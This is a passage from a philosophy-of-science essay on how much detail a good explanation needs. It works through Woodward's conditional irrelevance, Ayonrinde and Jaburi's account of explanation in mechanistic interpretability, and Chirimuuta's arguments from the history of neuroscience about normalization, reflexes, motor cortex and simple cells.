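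But Dexter doesn't exist, and the left hand had nothing to do with the death. The example shows that an irrelevant fact can clear up a mistake. Bradley grants that on this view anything can explain anything, given suitable beliefs. If so, little distinguishes an explanation from a complete record of what happened. Craver and Kaplan's rule is more plausible here because it excludes the left hand. Bradley's account of links survives the objection and removes one common reason for thinking omission is good in itself.

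### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance gives a precise test for when fine detail can go. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, defines it relative to an outcome. Call the outcome E, the coarse variable C and the fine-grained variable F. An intervention is a change that someone (or something) makes to a variable from outside, and that affects the outcome only through that variable. F is irrelevant to E conditional on C if

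1. some intervention on C changes E,
2. some intervention on F changes E, and
3. once C is fixed at a value, no intervention on F that is compatible with that value changes E.

Condition 2 means that the fine detail matters, but only through the coarse variable. Condition 3 is strict because it requires every arrangement of the fine detail compatible with C to give the same result, not just two of them.

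Suppose four neurons send signals to a fifth. Neurons 1 and 2 are on the left side of an animal's brain, and 3 and 4 are on the right. Each of the four is active or silent, so there are 16 possible patterns. The fifth neuron fires if its total input is at least 1.9. Let C be the number of active inputs and F the exact pattern. The table shows the six patterns in which two inputs are active, first with every connection at strength 1, then with strengths of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

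| Active inputs | Total, equal strengths | Fires? | Total, unequal strengths | Fires? | Active on left minus active on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | yes | 2.3 | yes | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | yes | 2.1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | yes | 2.1 | yes | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | yes | 2.0 | yes | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | yes | 2.0 | yes | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | yes | 1.8 | no | −2 |

When the four inputs are equally strong, the fifth neuron fires whenever two or more of them are active. Given the number of active inputs, it doesn't matter which ones they are, so one can replace the 16 patterns with five counts (0 to 4) without losing any information about when the neuron fires.

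With unequal strengths, the same rule is right for 15 of the 16 patterns and wrong when only 3 and 4 are active, so conditional irrelevance holds only approximately.

Suppose the inputs are equally strong again, but the outcome to be explained is which way the animal turns, and it turns towards the side with more active inputs. If two inputs are active, it may turn left, turn right or go straight on, depending on which two they are. The number of active inputs still determines whether the fifth neuron fires, but not the direction, although nothing about the neurons has changed. Woodward stresses that fine detail is only ever irrelevant to a particular outcome.

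In the exact case, Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the fine one, not that it is better. Franklin-Hall had objected that, by Woodward's own standards, lower-level explanations are always better because they can answer more questions about how things might have gone differently. Woodward replies that the extra questions aren't about E, the effect being explained. Given the count, knowing the exact pattern adds no information about whether the fifth neuron fires.

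He adds that an explanation counts only if someone can give it. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials. Feynman had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved, and an explanation presumably followed from it, but nobody had yet worked out how.

Coarse variables of this kind need not exist. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff use the phrase "model chaos" for a world in which large-scale behaviour depended on every small detail, so that an engineer modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks. In the actual world, engineers can ignore the quarks. Woodward is less hopeful about psychology. He finds it plausible that facts about the brain make a difference to many phenomena even when all the psychological variables are held fixed. In such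 cases, he thinks an explanation that mixes the two levels is better than a purely psychological one.

### When the exceptions are rare

Exact conditional irrelevance is probably uncommon, and Woodward allows two weaker versions. The fine detail may matter only at a few exceptional values, or it may be irrelevant within a range that includes the values "most likely to occur (at least around here right now)".

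The words in brackets matter. If all 16 patterns are equally common, the counting rule with unequal strengths is wrong about 6% of the time. If neurons 3 and 4 tend to be active together, and their pattern occurs 40% of the time, the same rule is wrong 40% of the time. Someone who wanted to keep the fifth neuron silent while two inputs were active would choose that pattern, so an approximation that is safe for ordinary inputs may fail when a person is looking for the exception.

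It is also unclear whether an approximate rule is a better explanation or only easier to use. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a post on a philosophy blog, notes that people often favour lossy compression, a simpler description that discards some information. Woodward treats the way people reason about causes as evidence for his theory. Yet he also holds that a causal explanation should capture as fully as possible what the outcome depends on, and a lossy rule fails to do that. He can reply that a very small or rare factor may not be worth including. But that reply justifies the omission by the effort it saves, so on relevant detail he ends up nearer to Craver and Kaplan than to critics such as Chirimuuta, who defends minimal models as explanations in their own right.

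### A complete description that explains little

Nobody has a complete description of a brain, so philosophers can only guess how good an explanation it would be. They can check this for a trained network, because its weights and the program that runs them are a complete description. Anyone who has both can calculate every activation, change any activation and repeat the run exactly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "straightforward explanation" for a trace of every step in a network's computation from the input x to the output y. The trace is a formal proof that the network gives y for x, so it can't be wrong about that output. But they think it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For the small version of GPT-2, a trace for a single token would include more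 than a hundred million multiplications.

A very small network shows what a detailed trace can miss. It takes two numbers, a and b. One artificial neuron subtracts b from a and turns any negative result into zero, and the network then adds b to get its output. For inputs 7 and 3, the trace is 7 − 3 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7. For inputs 3 and 7, it is 3 − 7 = −4, which becomes 0, then 0 + 7 = 7. Each trace establishes the output for one pair of inputs, but even a thousand traces would not state that the network returns the larger number by adding to b any amount by which a exceeds it. That description covers every input without mentioning particular numbers.

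This is strong evidence against the crude view that more detail always makes a better explanation, but it doesn't count against Craver and Kaplan, who can say that a trace includes both relevant and irrelevant facts without distinguishing them.

Trained networks pose a harder problem for Bradley. A network's full set of weights entails every true statement of the form "if the input is this, the output is that", so no explanation could be more informative. Bradley would have to say that the weights are objectively an excellent explanation and that people are too limited to use it. Woodward's requirement that someone exhibit the explanation also faces some difficulty. No one can calculate share prices from particle physics, but anyone with the weights can find out what the network would have done with a different input by running it. Woodward can still say that answers obtained one at a time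 don't show the pattern they belong to.

### Matching the network's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call faithfulness in the usual sense, which concerns only a network's outputs, behavioural faithfulness. They also want explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has more of this the more closely its intermediate values at each layer match the network's activations over some range of inputs.

In a rival account of the small network, the neuron calculates how far b exceeds a, and the network adds the result to a. This also gives the larger number every time, so the account is behaviourally faithful. But for inputs a = 7 and b = 3, the rival account gives the neuron an activation of 0, when its real activation is 4. If a researcher sets the neuron to zero, the rival account predicts that the output will still be 7, but the output falls to 3. Testing the intact network's outputs could not have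 revealed this error.

A good explanation must do more than match the steps, however, since the trace already matches them perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also ask that an explanation compress the data it covers into a much shorter account, using concepts a person can grasp. The two demands conflict, because the shortest account may match the steps badly. They suggest that the right compromise depends on the explanation's purpose. A rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a critical system may require a much more precise one.

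In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they give a formula that puts a price on detail:

score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise this score. The formula can be applied to the neuron with unequal connections, assuming that all 16 patterns are equally common and measuring both terms in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Someone who uses the simple counting rule and expects it to fail one time in 16 loses about 0.34 bits per observation. Including the exception in the rule adds 4 bits to its length once, because picking out one pattern from 16 takes 4 bits. The longer rule therefore has the better score from the twelfth observation on.

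If the exception were one pattern in a million, it would take more than 900,000 observations to justify mentioning it. On a modest set of test prompts, this score will therefore favor explanations that leave out rare failures. But a researcher can run a network as often as she likes, and enough runs will justify mentioning every real exception. No number of runs will justify including conditionally irrelevant detail, because it doesn't improve the predictions.

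All of this assumes that networks have coarse variables that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of what is important in a network's behaviour. They present it as a conjecture, offer no argument that it is true, and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. If it is false, a network may exhibit model chaos, in which case a short account of it will be wrong in ways that no one can list.

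### Whether there is one right way to divide a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure. They adapt a well-known argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't roughly true. They argue that networks' accurate predictions about new data would likewise be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to real structure in the world. This is a fair reason to expect some such structure, but not much reason to expect only one correct description of it.

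Williams and colleagues argue that the choice of a network's parts should depend on what one wants to explain, and that we shouldn't assume the network has one true decomposition. A simple example gives their position some support. Suppose a layer produces two activations, a and b, and the next layer uses only their sum. One researcher lists the parts as a and b, and another lists them as the sum and the difference. Each list can be calculated exactly from the other, so neither is false. But the second researcher can drop the difference without affecting the output, while the first can't drop anything. How much detail an account omits, and how much it could safely omit, therefore depends on how the researcher divides the network.

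This pluralism doesn't extend to explanations that contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. A difference in decomposition can't account for this, because a description in terms of a and b can be translated into one in terms of sums and differences, while contradictory accounts can't be translated into each other. At least one of the teams' accounts must be wrong about the steps, like the rival account of the small network.

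In a 2024 article, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook object that much research on explaining AI takes a system apart and explains the pieces separately, without showing how the trained system works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to work out an organism's functional organization, and they think that safety requires this kind of understanding. On their view, precise detail about one attention head is worth little until someone knows what the head contributes to the rest of the system, and a rough account of the whole may be worth more.

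That seems sensible as advice about where to start, but networks differ from organisms in ways that affect how much detail researchers must gather. Researchers can intervene on a network far more precisely than biologists can on an animal. But a biologist who has worked out what the kidney does in one rat can expect it to do the same in the next, because the two rats share ancestors. Two networks trained from different starting values may do the same task with quite different attention heads, so a researcher may have to learn the details again for each one.

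## Chirimuuta's case from the history of neuroscience

Mazviita Chirimuuta has twice argued against the demand for mechanistic detail. In 2014 she held that some of the best explanations in neuroscience don't describe mechanisms and wouldn't be improved by more facts about the parts. By 2024 she had come to doubt how much such explanations reveal about the brain itself. Both arguments draw on actual neuroscience research.

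### Normalization

Her main example in 2014 was a formula that the neuroscientist David Heeger published in 1992. It concerns neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of these neurons respond best to a bar at a particular angle. A neuron that responds best to vertical bars responds much less to a vertical bar when an experimenter lays a horizontal bar across it. A neuron that simply added up its inputs wouldn't do this, because the signals that reach it from the eye are the same with or without the horizontal bar.

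Heeger proposed that neighbouring neurons hold each other down, so that each one's response depends on how active the whole group is. In its general form the rule, called normalization, is

R = g·Dⁿ ÷ (sⁿ + ΣDⁿ)

R is the neuron's response, and D is its drive, the strength of the signal reaching it from the eye. The sum ΣDⁿ covers the neuron and its neighbours. The constant g sets the highest possible response, s sets how strong the drive must be before the response starts to level off, and n sets how steeply the response climbs.

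Suppose g is 100 spikes per second, s is 10 and n is 2, and the group has only two neurons, one preferring vertical bars and the other horizontal ones. A vertical bar gives the first neuron a drive of 20 and the second a drive of 0. The first neuron's response is

100 × 400 ÷ (100 + 400 + 0) = 80 spikes per second.

Now add a horizontal bar, which gives the second neuron a drive of 20. The first neuron's response becomes

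100 × 400 ÷ (100 + 400 + 400) ≈ 44 spikes per second.

Its own drive hasn't changed, but its response has dropped by nearly half.

Heeger thought this arrangement helped neurons stay selective as the contrast of an image rises. Suppose a tilted bar gives the first neuron a drive of 20 and the second a drive of 10. Their responses are 67 and 17, a ratio of four to one. Doubling the contrast doubles both drives, and the responses become 76 and 19, still four to one. If each neuron's sum had included only its own drive, the ratio would have fallen from 1.6 to about 1.2 when the contrast doubled. The two neurons would then have responded almost alike to a high-contrast bar, and the rest of the brain could hardly have worked out the bar's angle from their responses.

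The formula predicts recordings well, but its sum stands for some kind of inhibition without describing the mechanism. By Craver's standards, the formula is a mechanism sketch. In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed that the mechanism was shunting inhibition, in which the neighbours make a neuron's membrane leakier so that the same input has less effect. If they were right, a drug that blocks the inhibitory messenger GABA should have abolished the effect of the second bar, but it didn't.

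By 2012, Carandini and Heeger had come to present normalization as a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation that brains perform in many places. The same equation fits data from the retina, the insect olfactory system, the auditory system, and areas that combine several senses, though the mechanisms behind it appear to differ from place to place.

### Explaining a computation by its benefit

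Philosophers call a function multiply realized if different physical mechanisms carry it out. Chirimuuta argued that when a computation is multiply realized, studying the details of any one mechanism explains little, because the researcher misses what the cases share. For example, a full account of a fly's synapses would not mention the computation that the fly shares with a cat.

Levy and others had already defended models that leave out molecules. Chirimuuta calls these models A-minimal. They keep only the causes that make a difference, as Levy thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations do, and still describe a mechanism, though coarsely. She added another kind, the I-minimal model, with "I" for interpretative and informational. An I-minimal model ignores the biophysics and describes what information a neuron or group of neurons can process. Scientists use it to explain why the neurons should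 behave as they do. Normalization fits this description. A standard formula for what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to fits it more clearly, and none of the formula's parameters stands for a physical part.

Physicists have minimal models too, and for some of them they can derive mathematically why the small details of a material don't affect its behaviour near a change of phase. Chirimuuta grants that neuroscience has nothing so neat. In place of a derivation, she appeals to efficient coding, the idea that neurons should transmit as much useful information as they can for the energy they spend. The explanation goes in three steps:

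1. Work out, from information theory, how an ideal system would encode the signals that an animal receives.
2. Compare the ideal system with the real neurons.
3. If they match, explain the neurons' behaviour by the advantage it brings.

Natural images are highly repetitive. One patch of sky, for example, is much like the next. Neurons that all transmitted the same information would waste energy. In simulations published in 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalization reduces this repetition by making the signals of early visual and auditory neurons more independent of each other.

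This kind of explanation depends on some process, such as evolution, development or rapid adaptation, that tends to push neurons towards good solutions. It also supports predictions about changed conditions. For example, if the statistics of the images changed, the best code would change, and the neurons should change to match it. There is some evidence that they do, even over short periods. That evidence matters because it is easy to think of a benefit after the fact. Neuroscientists have credited normalization with at least six benefits, including sharper tuning, greater sensitivity and picking a winner among competing responses.

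In *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan replies that Chirimuuta's conclusion comes from confusions about the scope of mechanistic explanations and about why multiple realization matters. The point about scope seems right. A mantel clock and a quartz watch move their hands steadily by different means, but the clock's gears are no less important for explaining the clock. Similarly, an explanation of normalization in the cat doesn't have to cover the fly.

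The two positions answer different questions. Explaining why a particular cat's neuron responds less to two bars than to one requires describing what its parts do. The question of why cats and flies both normalize is closer to a historical one, and a shared benefit is a good answer to it. Siegel and Craver now apply the mapping requirement only to constitutive explanations, so they have no reason to object to that answer. Chirimuuta's case does count against Kaplan's earlier claim that every computational explanation is a kind of mechanistic one, but it doesn't show that mechanisms matter little in general. The equation fitted the data just as well when its inventors had the wrong mechanism in mind, and it took a drug experiment to expose the mistake. Predicting what another drug will do still requires knowing the mechanism.

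### Three ways to simplify a brain

In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) reports a "substantial turnaround" in her views about computational models after a sabbatical spent reading early twentieth-century philosophy and neurology. She had previously defended these models against the mechanists, but now asks what anyone can conclude from them about real brains.

Chirimuuta starts from the complexity of the brain. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and as many other cells. Each neuron in the cortex connects to roughly 10,000 others, and a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. Neurons also differ from one another, change over time and behave differently depending on what is going on around them. A grain of salt has a vast number of atoms too, but it is simpler because they are of two kinds in a regular array. Even in the roundworm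 *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, it is not obvious how they combine to produce its movements.

Neuroscientists cope with this in three main ways. One is mathematization, which puts quantities in place of things. Chirimuuta borrows an example from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who pointed out that counting fifty sheep means ignoring everything that lets the shepherd tell them apart. She therefore regards even the most detailed mathematical model as an abstraction, and she thinks most such models are idealizations too.

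Another strategy is reduction, in which scientists simplify the thing they study as well as their description of it. They cut a part out, or keep the animal in tightly controlled conditions, and assume that the part behaves much the same way in its normal place. The remaining strategy is analogy with an artefact. Machines are simpler than brains and have known purposes, so comparing a brain with one gives scientists a reason to ignore whatever doesn't seem to serve the purpose. The three strategies support each other. Machine parts are interchangeable and keep their properties when removed, so anyone who sees the brain as a machine will naturally count its parts and take them out one at a time.

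This work often produces an ideal pattern, Chirimuuta's term for a regularity that is neater than anything found outside the model or the laboratory, just as a perfect sphere is neater than any real ball. Physicists have disagreed about why such neatness is worth having. Galileo thought that nature was written in mathematics, so a simple law was likely to be true. Three centuries later, Pierre Duhem thought that scientists choose simple formulas because of "the weakness of our minds". Chirimuuta sides with Duhem, and her history of neuroscience is meant to show the consequences of his view.

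### The reflex theory

In a knee jerk, a tap stretches a muscle, a sensory nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord, and a motor nerve makes the muscle contract. From the late nineteenth century until the 1920s, many scientists believed that the whole nervous system was built from loops like this one. *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain* (Chirimuuta, 2024) presents this theory as a case of "simplification gone wrong".

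The physiologist Jacques Loeb called reflexes the "simple elementary components" of the nervous system and hoped to explain complex behaviour in terms of them, much as physicists analyse a complicated motion into simple ones. On this view, a dog that catches a ball performs a coordinated series of reflexes. Ivan Pavlov extended the idea to learning. Puppies salivate at food from birth, and they learn from experience to salivate at a new stimulus such as a bell. In 1930 the psychologist Franklin Fearing compared the influence of reflex theory with that of Newton's ideas in physics.

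Charles Sherrington, a leading physiologist of the period, removed the cerebral cortex from cats and dogs, or decapitated them, to see the elements in their pure form, without the higher centres inhibiting the spinal cord. This was reduction in both senses, since he isolated a part and made it behave more simply. He got repeatable results, and the theory gave psychologists and physiologists a common framework. Textbooks still describe the reflex arc, and some modern research on learning from reward builds on Pavlov's work.

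The method hid how much reflexes depend on the rest of the animal. A building block has to stay the same when it is used, but reflexes changed. Sherrington himself noticed that the patch of skin from which he could trigger a given reflex shifted with the animal's posture. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who treated people with brain damage, argued that everything in an organism affects everything else to some degree. A doctor who traced a patient's difficulty to one broken reflex would have set aside most of the relevant facts, and might forget they existed.

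After Chirimuuta presented this history at a workshop, the philosopher Oron Shagrir objected that all science simplifies, so the failure of the reflex theory shows only that one simplification was bad. She agreed, but said the interesting question is which simplifications to choose and how radical to make them. She thinks biologists have borrowed too many from physics, whose objects are simpler. Her answer is sensible, but it doesn't give scientists a way to tell a good simplification from a bad one before the results come in.

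Nedah Nemati takes up this problem in a 2026 symposium on the book, which Haueis summarizes in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*. Nemati suggests that what makes a simplification productive depends on the particular experiment. Tools such as the Skinner box, a cage in which an animal presses a lever for food, are productive because their material properties let researchers work efficiently. This explains why scientists adopt such tools, but efficiency can't be the whole test of a productive simplification. Sherrington's preparations were also efficient, and they did teach physiologists about the spinal cord, but people were mistaken to generalize from them to the intact animal.

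Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, draws a narrower lesson. He thinks Chirimuuta wrongly equates reductionism with atomism, the search for basic parts that never change. Many mechanists today, including Burnston, divide a system into parts without assuming that each part does the same thing in every context. If he is right, the reflex theory failed because it treated the parts as fixed, and its failure is no argument against looking for parts. The history supports him, because Sherrington's discovery about posture concerned how a part's behaviour varied, and a mechanist could have built it into a better account.

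### The brain as a computer

The reflex theory lost influence around the middle of the twentieth century partly because scientists had found a new machine to compare the brain with. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an extremely simple model neuron that fires whenever the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs of strength 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs are active, so it acts as a logical "and". If the threshold is 1, it fires if either input is active, so it acts as an "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such neurons could form a digital computing machine.

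The mathematician Seymour Papert found this liberating because it removed the biology of individual cells from the problem. Engineering also gave scientists a respectable way to talk about purpose. Biologists had been wary of asking what a process was for, but the question is uncontroversial when applied to a circuit that an engineer has designed. Chirimuuta credits this line of work with artificial neural networks, which she calls hugely successful as a technology.

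John von Neumann, who helped design the first digital computers, wrote that it didn't follow from McCulloch and Pitts's result that the functions they had dropped from the nerve cell "are not essential". Some of them do seem to matter. For example, a unit that only adds leaves out dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites produce spikes of their own, and researchers have modelled them as small neural networks.

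According to Chirimuuta's précis of *The Brain Abstracted*, people who believe that the mind is literally a computation commit the fallacy of misplaced concreteness by mistaking an abstract model for the concrete thing it models. She regards a computational model of the brain as an analogy that is accurate in some respects and badly wrong in others. She also holds that the laws of nature prevent any program on an ordinary digital computer from having the general intelligence and sentience of an animal.

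Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, questions whether a "simplified" model must be "very different" from what it represents. A free tourist map leaves out nearly everything but still shows landmarks in the right places. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations don't explain everything about neurons, but they capture something. Figdor argues that neuroscientists need to know which omitted features matter, and why.

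Chirimuuta replied that artificial networks leave out, for example, the anatomy of neurons, even though a neuron's shape affects what it does, and the chemistry that adjusts how neurons respond. She added that structure and function go together in biology. A protein does its job because of the way it folds, so one shouldn't expect to copy what a brain does while copying almost nothing of how it is built. Figdor accepted that current models are deficient but not that better ones are impossible.

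Figdor has the stronger argument about impossibility. An omission that matters shows that a model is incomplete, but to show that no computer could ever make up the difference, one would have to name the property that matters and explain why a computer can't reproduce it. Chirimuuta leaves open how far one might get with hardware built to resemble neurons. Burnston objects that she overlooks analogue computation, which uses continuous quantities and is what many neuroscientists now mean by computing. Burnston also objects that she flatly denies that the brain could be a computer, though she holds that every description of the brain simplifies from some standpoint. None of these objections refutes her weaker claim that a model's success at one task doesn't make what it leaves out irrelevant to another.

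She treats neural representation in a similar way. Neuroscientists who describe a neuron as representing an edge are comparing it with a public sign, such as a signal or a word, and the comparison lets them skip the long chain of causes between the edge and the neuron. Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, agrees about the analogy but denies that its purpose is to simplify. Coelho Mollo argues that cognitive scientists want to explain how an animal's behaviour relates to distant things, so they need to describe the neuron's relation to those things, and the intervening steps would answer a different question. Coelho Mollo also thinks that a notion used in so many successful explanations probably captures something real, if only approximately. Chirimuuta answered that the abstraction does serve the purpose Coelho Mollo describes, but she resists the demand that scientists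 justify talk of representation by reducing it to information theory and evolutionary biology.

### Motor cortex

The third case concerns the motor cortex, which helps control movement. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues proposed that each neuron there has a preferred direction and fires most when the arm moves that way. If each neuron is drawn as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, longer when the neuron fires faster, then adding up the arrows gives the direction of the movement. The theory requires the preferences to stay fixed, but the link between a neuron's firing and the direction of movement turned out to be unstable, sometimes from one trial to the next.

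Researchers responded by looking for stability in whole populations. Juan Gallego and colleagues (2017) used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variance in a recording, and found patterns that stayed consistent across trials and across different tasks. An invented example with two neurons shows how this can happen:

| Reach | Neuron 1 (spikes per second) | Neuron 2 (spikes per second) | Sum | Difference |
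|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, trial 1 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| Left, trial 2 | 16 | 24 | 40 | −8 |
| Right, trial 1 | 64 | 56 | 120 | 8 |
| Right, trial 2 | 56 | 64 | 120 | −8 |

Neither neuron fires at the same rate in both leftward trials, but the sum of their rates is always 40 for left and 120 for right. The sum accounts for 96% of the variance, so a researcher who wants a short description will keep it and drop the difference between the rates as noise. The difference may be noise, but if it reflected the animal's posture or what it had learned since the last trial, she would have discarded that information.

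A dynamical model then describes how the few combinations that remain change from moment to moment, using a rule of the form

next state = F(current state)

where F stays the same throughout. This gives scientists a compact description of a changing system. For Chirimuuta, it also explains change by something that never changes, while a living brain keeps altering its own connections, and perhaps never goes through the same sequence of events twice. She calls this the Heraclitean brain, after the Greek philosopher who held that everything flows. She has no quarrel with the analysis itself. Her objection is to the assumption, which she traces back to the reflex theory, that the stable part of the activity must be the part that explains.

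The comparison with the reflex theory seems a little unfair. Scientists found that neither simple reflexes nor the preferences of single neurons were stable. The population patterns passed a similar test, which they could have failed. This is evidence that they reflect something about the motor cortex, at least in the tasks researchers have tried.

In her exchange with Figdor, Chirimuuta argues more generally that a theory explains only if the best-qualified specialists could understand it. She says people can't make sense of relationships in a space of more than about ten dimensions, and the brain activity that matters for a task probably has more than that, particularly outside the laboratory. She concludes that neuroscientists can have many partial theories but never a single theory of how the brain gives rise to cognition.

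The weak point in Chirimuuta's argument is the inference that a system with many dimensions cannot be understood. A gas has far more than ten dimensions, yet physicists understand its pressure because most of the detail is conditionally irrelevant. Chirimuuta doubts that this is true of brains, since their parts are so varied. The doubt is reasonable, but only research on particular brain functions can settle it.

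### Haptic realism

In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta rejects the standard that a good theory should describe nature exactly as it is apart from us. If every theory in neuroscience simplifies, one might conclude by that standard that they are all false. She proposes haptic realism, named after the sense of touch. When a person feels the shape of an object in the dark, what she learns is about a real object, but it also depends on how she handles it. Scientists likewise learn about brains by cutting, stimulating, training and modelling them, generally with some practical aim.

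In Chirimuuta's view, the same simplifications explain both the success of neuroscience and its limits. Complexity makes it hard to do anything useful, so scientists isolate the few dependencies that matter for a treatment or a device, and a distorted description may serve them better than a faithful one. A working technology therefore doesn't prove that the theory behind it is true of the brain in general. She argues that, strictly speaking, most results about the neural basis of cognition hold only under laboratory conditions.

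Chirimuuta worries about this in the case of brains because neurons adapt to the stimuli they receive, so an experimenter who shows an animal only simple patterns may get unusually simple responses. A stone dropped in a vacuum doesn't adapt to its conditions in this way. She compares the worst case to a physics that covered only falls without air resistance and so couldn't explain how a leaf glides, though she doesn't think neuroscience is in quite so bad a state.

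Haueis reports two challenges from Zoe Drayson, another contributor to the symposium. The first is that a realist can accept convoluted theories and irregular models, provided that they give knowledge of a world independent of our minds. The second is that even if scientists get their knowledge by handling things for practical ends, this needn't affect whether it is true. The second challenge is somewhat persuasive. "This neuron responds in this way to these stimuli in this apparatus" may be true even if it took a lot of work to make the neuron respond that way. But where the experiment has shaped the response, the statement is about the brain in that apparatus, and extending it to the brain in general takes further evidence. Drayson's realist and Chirimuuta could both accept this limit.

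Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues challenge Chirimuuta's idea of ideal patterns. She wants to stay neutral about whether these patterns exist in nature, but this is hard to reconcile with haptic realism, which says that scientists interact with brains. Interaction is a causal notion, and the causes involved either exist independently of us or they don't. It is similarly hard to treat neurons both as real things that an electrode can touch and as ideal patterns that science has partly constructed. She could reply that the cell is real and the tidy description of its behaviour is the ideal pattern, but then she would no longer be neutral about the cell.

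In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Kirchhoff criticizes a related inference, the "literalist fallacy", without naming Chirimuuta. The fallacy is to conclude that scientific theories are mere instruments because parts of their models match nothing in the world. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Kirchhoff adds that most models combine idealized parts with parts of other kinds. For example, frictionless planes don't exist, but a model that includes one may still have the right angle for the slope. This is an objection to inferring antirealism directly from idealization, but it doesn't answer most of Chirimuuta's case, because she relies as much on what experimenters do to the brain as on what modellers leave out.

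Chirimuuta answered all seven commentaries in the same issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. The abstract of her "Responses to commentaries" groups the answers into three themes: the epistemology of science, metaphysical concerns, and the relations between science, technology and philosophy. She states her position on realism most plainly in her reply to Coelho Mollo. She wrote there that the world is too complex for a clean unification of the sciences "without gross distortion of reality", and added, "At heart, I am a realist!" Her scepticism is thus about the neatness of scientific descriptions, and it presupposes a messier reality that they distort.

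### Prediction and comprehension

Simplified models are easy to understand but often predict poorly in richer conditions. As a doctoral student, Chirimuuta tested whether a simple model of the visual cortex could predict how well people would spot small differences between photographs, with mixed results. Neuroscientists now also use artificial networks with many layers, which predict better but are harder to understand. These networks can predict the responses of neurons at several stages of the visual system, but their predictions come from a huge number of small adjustments made in training, and she doubts that anyone can say which of these matter.

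Chirimuuta's explanation for this starts with the history of physics. Mechanics began as a theory of machines such as pulleys and catapults, and scientists came to understand the heavens by treating them as another machine. More generally, she thinks science gives people an understanding of artefacts, including specially bred animals and simplified models, which then stand in for nature. The method works as long as people understand the artefact, but even the makers of the artificial networks used as stand-ins for the brain don't fully understand them.

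An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, raises the same worry about the large models that companies are now training on brain recordings. Scientists who couldn't understand the brain may not be able to understand the model either. The article presents mechanistic interpretability as a response to this problem.

Burnston thinks Chirimuuta gives up too early on understanding the networks. He writes that she assumes they are unintelligible, although many researchers are trying to find shorter descriptions of them and relate those descriptions to the brain. He also reads her as suggesting that scientists might stretch "understanding" to cover merely being able to predict. She is less accommodating in the preface to her book, where she asks what could be more hubristic than to intervene in a system "without even the attempt at understanding" it.

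Burnston is right that the matter is open. The circuit that completes repeated sequences in a small transformer is a counterexample to any claim that trained networks are completely opaque. It is also the kind of case Chirimuuta warns about. Such a small network is a reduced preparation in much the same sense as Sherrington's cats, and someone has to check how much of the simple account still holds in larger models.

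## Tests of simple and detailed models against brain recordings

Chirimuuta warns that tidy results may hold only under laboratory conditions. Neuroscientists can check this by fitting a model to recordings made with simple stimuli, then testing how well it predicts responses to natural scenes. Much of this work concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, the area Heeger meant his normalization formula to describe.

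### The simple cell

In 1962 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple cells, V1 neurons that respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle and position. In the standard model, a simple cell applies a filter and then a threshold, the same arithmetic an artificial neuron uses. The filter multiplies the brightness at each point in a small patch of the image by a weight and adds the results, and the threshold turns a negative total into zero.

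Suppose the patch has three columns, with weights of −1, 2 and −1. A bright bar in the middle column gives a total of 2, so the cell fires. The same bar in the left column gives −1, which becomes 0. If all three columns are bright, the total is 0. The model cell therefore responds to a vertical bar in one place but not to uniform lighting.

*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes a test of the filter on its own. Experimenters flashed 500 photographs at anaesthetised ferrets and compared the responses of simple cells with the filter's predictions. For the best-predicted cell, the correlation was 0.73, or about 53% of the variance. The photograph that excited this cell most contained an edge at the expected place and angle.

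Chirimuuta treats the simple cell as one of her ideal patterns. On her account, a simplified model and a simplified experiment support each other. Bars and gratings suit a model that adds up its inputs, and a neuron tested only with these stimuli will tend to look as if it adds up its inputs too.

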